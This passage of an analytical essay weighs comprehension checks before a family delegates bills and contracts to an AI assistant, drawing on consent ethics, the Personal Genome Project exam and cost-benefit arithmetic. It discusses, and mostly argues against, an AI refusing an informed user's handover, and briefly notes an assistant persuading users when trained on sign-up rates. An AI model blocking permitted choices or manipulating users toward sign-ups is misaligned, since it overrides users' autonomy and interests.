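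A provider that keeps the explanation in-house can at least keep sign-up rates and customer ratings out of the assistant's training. It could also limit the length of each message. In the debating experiments, limits on length and speed removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, but those debaters still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points. Shorter messages would therefore reduce persuasion without eliminating it, and they could leave out the exit fee unless the provider decided in advance which risks to include.

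A two-day waiting period would give the family time to think and to talk to someone other than the assistant. The persuasion probably won't fade much in that time, since more than a third of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. But the father could mention the electricity contract to his partner, who may remember that their lease ends in May. The assistant can draft payments in the meantime so that no bill goes unpaid. It shouldn't send reminders that praise the mandate, and if the family never replies, it should take that as a "no".

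## Whether an AI assistant should refuse a handover until the check is passed

After the two-day wait, the father may reply that he wants the full mandate while still believing that switching off the assistant cancels the electricity contract. A comprehension gate is a rule that an authorization takes effect only after the person passes a comprehension check. The assistant would then have to refuse him. This would protect him from a fee he doesn't expect, but it would also let software overrule an adult about his own bills. Whether that is justified depends partly on whether his "yes" counts as consent.

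### Whether valid consent requires understanding

According to the standard view in research ethics, consent is valid only if people understand everything that researchers are obliged to tell them. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, point out that people rarely act on this view. Many participants in clinical trials fail simple questions about their own trials, yet hardly anyone calls for the trials to stop.

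Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, concludes that the standard view mistakes full comprehension, an ethical aspiration, for a minimum standard. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, takes his argument to be that understanding matters because it lets people protect their interests. On this argument, someone who misjudges a trial's risks is still protected if independent reviewers have found that the trial is good for its participants, even without counting its value to science. Bromwich replies that hardly any trials meet this condition, because research usually adds blood tests or scans that carry some risk and don't help the participant.

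For the household, this argument would support letting the assistant pay regular bills without a test if an independent body had checked that the arrangement was safe. It gives much less support to letting the assistant sign contracts without a test, because no outside reviewer can know whether the family is about to move.

Sreenivasan has since added another argument in a lecture, available as the University of Oxford's *Waiver or Understanding*. In many places, people may decline some of the standard information and still agree to take part in research. If that option is justified, understanding the skipped information can't be a condition of valid consent. One of his examples is a dying patient who has already decided to join a trial, her only remaining chance of treatment, and fears that the details of its risks would scare her off. People also disagree with experts about what is worth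 knowing. In a survey he cites, 95 percent of ethics board members rated the right to withdraw as extremely important information, compared with 58 percent of research subjects. A mother who wants the assistant to "just pay everything" and spare her the details is making a similar choice, and a check she can't waive would prevent her from making it.

Walker (2012) puts the requirement somewhere between these positions. Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* quotes Walker's argument that a doctor must ensure the patient understands what the doctor will do, under every description for which it would be wrong to act without specific consent. By this standard, the household would have to understand that the assistant will read private email, spend the family's money and sign contracts in its name, but probably not how the assistant ranks suppliers.

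Millum and Bromwich separate what people must be told from what they must understand. They imagine a researcher testing a drug with several risks. If she knows about only two of them and discloses both, the volunteer's consent is valid even if a third risk comes to light later. If she also knows about the third and hides it, his consent is invalid because she controls his decision by withholding information, even though he understands the same facts in both cases. On this account, a provider must disclose exit fees because it knows about them and customers would expect to be told about them.

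People must understand much less, namely that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. The father seems to meet all three conditions, since he knows that the assistant may sign contracts, and the exit fee is only a risk. But Millum and Bromwich also hold that people must understand how their consent changes other people's rights and duties. Signing a contract creates duties that outlast the mandate. A father who thinks they end when he presses "Stop assistant" has arguably misunderstood the permission itself. An act is easier to distinguish from its risks in surgery, where an infection is separate from the incision.

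Dougherty considers this minimum too low. In his view, consent is invalid if it results from the person being in a poor position to decide, even if the other party did everything it could to help. If the father would have agreed even knowing that the contract continues, his consent doesn't result from his mistake, so the mistake doesn't undo it. A comprehension check can reveal the mistake but not whether it affected his decision, so the assistant should correct him and then ask, "Do you still want me to sign contracts?"

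Even valid consent may not be enough to go ahead. Millum and Bromwich describe Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that will implant a device in his brain. His consent might meet their minimum standard for validity, but they argue that researchers also have a duty to help people decide well. This duty grows with the stakes and can justify a test of understanding. For low-risk research, they cite a study of consent to biobanks in which a third of potential participants still did not understand all the required facts after a review and a retest. A panel of experts had agreed that these facts were necessary for valid consent, but for several of the facts, more than 30 percent of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had misunderstood.

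### Soft paternalism

The philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross a damaged bridge without knowing the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain soft paternalism, the view that we may interfere with people for their own good only to find out whether they are acting voluntarily and knowingly. A gate is this kind of interference, since it delays the father until the assistant has checked whether he understands.

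Joel Feinberg developed the best-known version of this position. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg would protect a choice from interference if it is "voluntary enough". Careless thinking or a mistake about an important fact makes a choice less voluntary. The larger and more irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. A mandate to pay the usual phone bill would require very little voluntariness, while a mandate to sign year-long contracts would require more.

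This standard also requires the assistant to accept the handover once the father shows that he knows the contract will continue, even if the provider thinks he is being foolish and even if he may regret it in June. Arneson gives the example of young people who choose to smoke, knowing that older smokers often wish they had never started. On Feinberg's view, their present choice still counts.

Arneson himself thinks an absolute rule against overriding voluntary choices is implausible, because some interferences barely restrict people while preventing enormous harm. A seat-belt law, for example, restricts people far less than a law dictating their religion. A short check on a mandate also restricts people very little, but it usually prevents only a small harm. Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and a provider that turns down a mandate doesn't threaten anyone with prison. The family can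 still pay its own bills, so the provider needs less justification than a legislature, unless the customer can't manage the bills without help.

Customers should never have to pass a check before they can decline, reduce or revoke a mandate. Bromwich points out that someone who refuses a procedure out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has violated their rights. Someone who consents in ignorance may let others do things that would otherwise wrong them.

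### The Personal Genome Project's entrance exam

The Harvard Personal Genome Project publishes volunteers' genomes and health records and does not promise them privacy. Volunteers must first pass an online exam. The project's *Informed Consent for Eligibility Screening* describes an exam of 15 to 45 questions. People must answer every question correctly, but they can make as many attempts as they need. The exam is still required to join, according to the project's *Participating in the Harvard PGP*.

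*Harvard Personal Genome Project* (Ball, Bobe and colleagues, 2014) reports that of 2,294 accounts created between June 2012 and December 2013, about half (1,143) led to enrolment and 674 stopped at the exam. Some of these 674 people may have found the exam too hard or too long. Others may have learned from the study guide that they didn't want to publish their genome, in which case the exam worked as intended. The figures don't separate the two groups, and a provider would need to know which was larger before copying the design.

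Fewer than 1 percent of enrolled participants later withdrew, none of them because of a study in which outside researchers tested whether they could identify people from the project's data. Ball and colleagues take this as evidence that participants had understood that their data were public. It is weak evidence that the exam worked, because there was no comparison group without one, and people willing to sit an exam to make their genome public are probably unusually committed. They may also see little point in withdrawing after the data have been public for months.

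People could pass an earlier version of the exam by trial and error. According to the Personal Genome Project's *Improved enrollment exam PGP study guide* (2012), they had to answer every question in a module correctly, but the website didn't tell them which answers were wrong. One in ten of the people who eventually enrolled took the nine-question module on risks and benefits at least a dozen times, and some were apparently searching for the right combination of answers. Someone who knew seven answers and had three options for each of the other two could pass by trying all nine combinations, without learning anything about the risks.

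The project reduced the modules to no more than six questions and added study material that people could consult during the test. The share of accounts that led to enrolment rose from 41.1 percent before May 2012 to 49.8 percent afterwards. The new exam may have contributed to the rise, but other things could have changed too.

The choice of questions also matters. The Personal Genome Project UK's *PGP exam questions* includes one on the ethical principles in the Belmont Report, an American document on research ethics. Someone could get this wrong and still understand that a stranger might identify them from their genome. Another is whether taking part is voluntary, required by law, or automatic for anyone who passes the exam, which few people would get wrong. A provider should block people only over questions whose answers matter to their decision.

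### Gates in medicine and finance

Financial regulators have tried both lenient and strict checks. Under the EU's 2020 crowdfunding regulation, platforms must test the knowledge of inexperienced investors. People who do badly receive a warning that they could lose all their money, and can invest once they acknowledge it. They also have four days to withdraw an offer. The UK's rules on promoting cryptoassets, which took effect in October 2023, are stricter. A firm has to judge that the product is appropriate for the customer before it processes an order, and first-time customers have to wait 24 hours.

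In the United States, the iPLEDGE programme controls access to isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. When it began in 2006, patients who could become pregnant had to answer comprehension questions before each month's supply. Withholding the drug until a patient passes is easier to defend than refusing to take over household bills, because the harm is severe and permanent and falls partly on a child. The programme also required pregnancy tests and contraception, so we can't tell from the number of pregnancies among its patients how much the questions contributed.

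### How often a gate gets it wrong

In an invented example, 1,000 customers take a comprehension check. Of these, 600 understand the mandate, and 90 percent of them pass. The other 400 don't understand it, but 30 percent of them pass anyway, by guessing or because the questions don't cover what they misunderstood.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the mandate | 540 | 60 |
| Don't understand it | 120 | 280 |

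The share of successful customers who understand the mandate is:

540/(540 + 120) = 82%

Without the gate, it would be 60 percent. The gate improves that figure but also blocks 60 people who understand the mandate, or 10 percent of that group.

If a better explanation meant that 900 of the 1,000 customers understood the mandate before the check, the same test would block 90 of them and only 70 of the 100 who didn't. More than half of the refusals would be mistakes. A provider that improves its explanations should therefore reconsider whether it still needs to block customers who fail the check.

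The check quickly becomes less effective when people can retake the same questions. The table assumes that nobody learns between attempts and that each attempt is an independent chance to pass.

| Attempts allowed | Pass and understand | Pass without understanding | Share of those passing who understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 120 | 82% |
| 3 | 599 | 263 | 69% |
| 5 | 600 | 333 | 64% |
| 10 | 600 | 389 | 61% |

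After ten attempts the gate has almost no effect. Real customers learn something from failing, but they may also remember which answers were wrong, making it easier to guess.

Teaching people between attempts and then asking new questions works much better than simply repeating the test. Suppose an explanation after the first attempt helps half of the 280 people who failed and didn't understand. On a second attempt with the same pass rates, 126 of the 140 people it helped would pass, along with 54 of the 60 who had understood but failed the first time and 42 of the 140 who still didn't understand. Across both attempts, 720 people who understand and 162 who don't would have passed. The share of people who passed and understand would still be 82 percent, but the provider would serve 180 more people who understand than after the first attempt. Simply repeating the test would have lowered the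 share to 74 percent.

### Losses avoided and benefits forgone

A gate also takes something from the people it correctly blocks, because many who misunderstand a mandate would still have gained from it. Suppose the household-bills mandate is worth $150 a year to every customer, and each check takes $5 worth of the customer's time. Customers who misunderstand it also lose an average of *L* dollars a year through mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Compared with letting everyone in, a gate with one attempt gives customers a total gain of:

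280 × (L − 150) − 60 × 150 − 1,000 × 5

This is positive only if *L* is above $200. If one in ten of those who misunderstand pays a $150 exit fee, *L* is $15 and the gate leaves customers $51,800 worse off in total. If one in ten is bound to an unwanted one-year contract at $190 a month, *L* is $228 and customers gain $7,840.

The result changes if people who fail can still have a smaller mandate. Suppose the assistant pays their bills but can't sign contracts, which keeps $100 of the $150 benefit and removes the risk of contract losses. The gain becomes:

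280 × (L − 50) − 60 × 50 − 1,000 × 5

The check is now worthwhile once *L* is above about $79, and for the unwanted contracts the gain rises from $7,840 to $41,840. For the exit fee alone, even this smaller restriction costs more than it saves, so the assistant should correct the mistake and let the customer decide.

These calculations leave out harm to other people, such as a friend who emailed the user about her divorce. Limiting what the assistant can read would protect her better than making the user pass a check before the handover.

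### What should happen after a failed check

A provider has several options besides refusing the handover, and the best one depends on how much the customer could lose and whether they could undo it.

| Response | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, then the customer may continue | Small or reversible losses, such as an incorrect instruction for a monthly payment | People may click through it |
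| Smaller mandate | A mistake about one power, such as signing contracts | Some customers lose a benefit they wanted |
| Waiting period | A customer who seems rushed or has just had a persuasive conversation | Time alone doesn't correct a mistake |
| Help from a person | A customer who still has a gap after several explanations | Staff time |
| No handover until the customer passes | Large losses that nobody can limit or reverse | Blocks some people who understand |

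The father misunderstood only the power over contracts, so the assistant can start paying bills, draft any contract for him to sign himself, and offer him the check again whenever he likes. This gives him most of what he wanted, but it requires software that can grant the two powers separately.

A warning works better if it identifies the user's mistake. "You could lose money" could apply to any handover and will soon become familiar. A specific warning gives the user the fact they were missing: "You told us that stopping the assistant ends the contract. It doesn't, and leaving early may cost $150." A user who then chooses to continue may understand the contract better than someone who guessed the right answer in a quiz.

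A fuller explanation from a person can help more people pass a check. Mantell, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, reports a study in Haiti in which a Haitian social worker used visual props to give some potential research participants a fuller explanation. In that group, 80 percent passed a test on a complex consent form, a higher share than among people who had the standard consent process. Daniel Fitzgerald, who led the study, concluded that people could understand such a form if researchers explained it carefully enough.

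Refusing a handover until the check is passed makes sense for a few powers, such as borrowing against the family's home or moving its pension. One wrong approval could cost the family more than it would save from years of delegated bill-paying. But even for these powers, a cap on the amount or a delay before the transaction becomes final could reduce the harm without testing anyone.

AI developers' published rules for their models generally favour letting users decide. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy when a legal activity is dangerous only to them, and generally lean towards autonomy. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant that thinks a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals should briefly raise the concern, then respect the user's decision once they have understood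 the concern. Both rules are more consistent with giving a specific warning and letting the user choose than with refusing the handover until they pass the check. However, OpenAI's rule assumes that the user has understood the concern, which an assistant can't know without some kind of check.

### People a gate would exclude

The Personal Genome Project required its first ten participants to have a master's degree in genetics or equivalent training. This ensured understanding but excluded nearly everyone, and the project later replaced the requirement with the exam so that people could teach themselves. A comprehension check for an AI assistant can also exclude people, though fewer, if it measures reading or writing ability along with understanding.

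Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 customers, 600 understand the mandate. In the first group, 90 percent of those 600 pass the check. The second group takes it in a second language, and only 70 percent of the 600 pass. The check therefore blocks 60 people who understand in the first group and 180 in the second. The provider would miss this difference if it looked only at the overall pass rate, so it should compare the numbers of wrongly blocked customers across language, education and disability groups. This requires an independent measure of understanding, such as an interview in the customer's first language, for at least a sample of those who fail.

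The customers most likely to fail the check may also need the assistant most. Someone with poor eyesight, dyslexia or a brain injury may want help with bills because forms are hard for them. If the assistant refuses the handover, they go back to the forms. The provider should offer the check aloud, in other languages and without a time limit, and let a trusted relative help explain. The relative shouldn't answer for the customer, because the check is meant to test the customer's understanding. A customer who still can't explain what contracts involve could give the assistant a mandate for the water bill alone.

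### Borrowed answers and less careful products

Customers can also paste the provider's questions into another AI system and copy its reply. The record would then contain a fluent explanation that the customer may not have read. A provider that tries to detect this is likely to misjudge some customers, because an articulate customer may write a polished answer unaided, and someone who struggles with writing may use AI only to phrase what they already understand.

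Questions about the customer's own plans are harder to outsource. Another AI system can explain exit fees, but it won't have the date the family's lease ends in May unless someone provides it. A customer who provides that date and then discusses the answer has done much of the thinking the check was meant to prompt. For small mandates, the provider probably shouldn't put much effort into preventing copying, since customers who copy answers mostly put only themselves at risk. For a power large enough to justify a hard gate, a short conversation with staff would be a better check than a written answer.

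Customers who fail the check, or who resent being tested, may choose an assistant without one. In the invented example, the check blocks 280 people who misunderstand the mandate. If half of them move to a product with no check and lose twice what they would have lost with the original assistant, their extra losses cancel everything the check saved by protecting the other half. The original provider's records would still show a success, because the losses would happen on another product.

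A smaller mandate gives these customers less reason to leave, since the assistant still pays their bills. The law could also require every provider to use the same check, as EU and UK rules do for crowdfunding platforms and cryptoasset firms. But the requirement would have to cover general-purpose agents as well as products sold for paying bills, or the father could still give his bank password to an agent that doesn't run the check.
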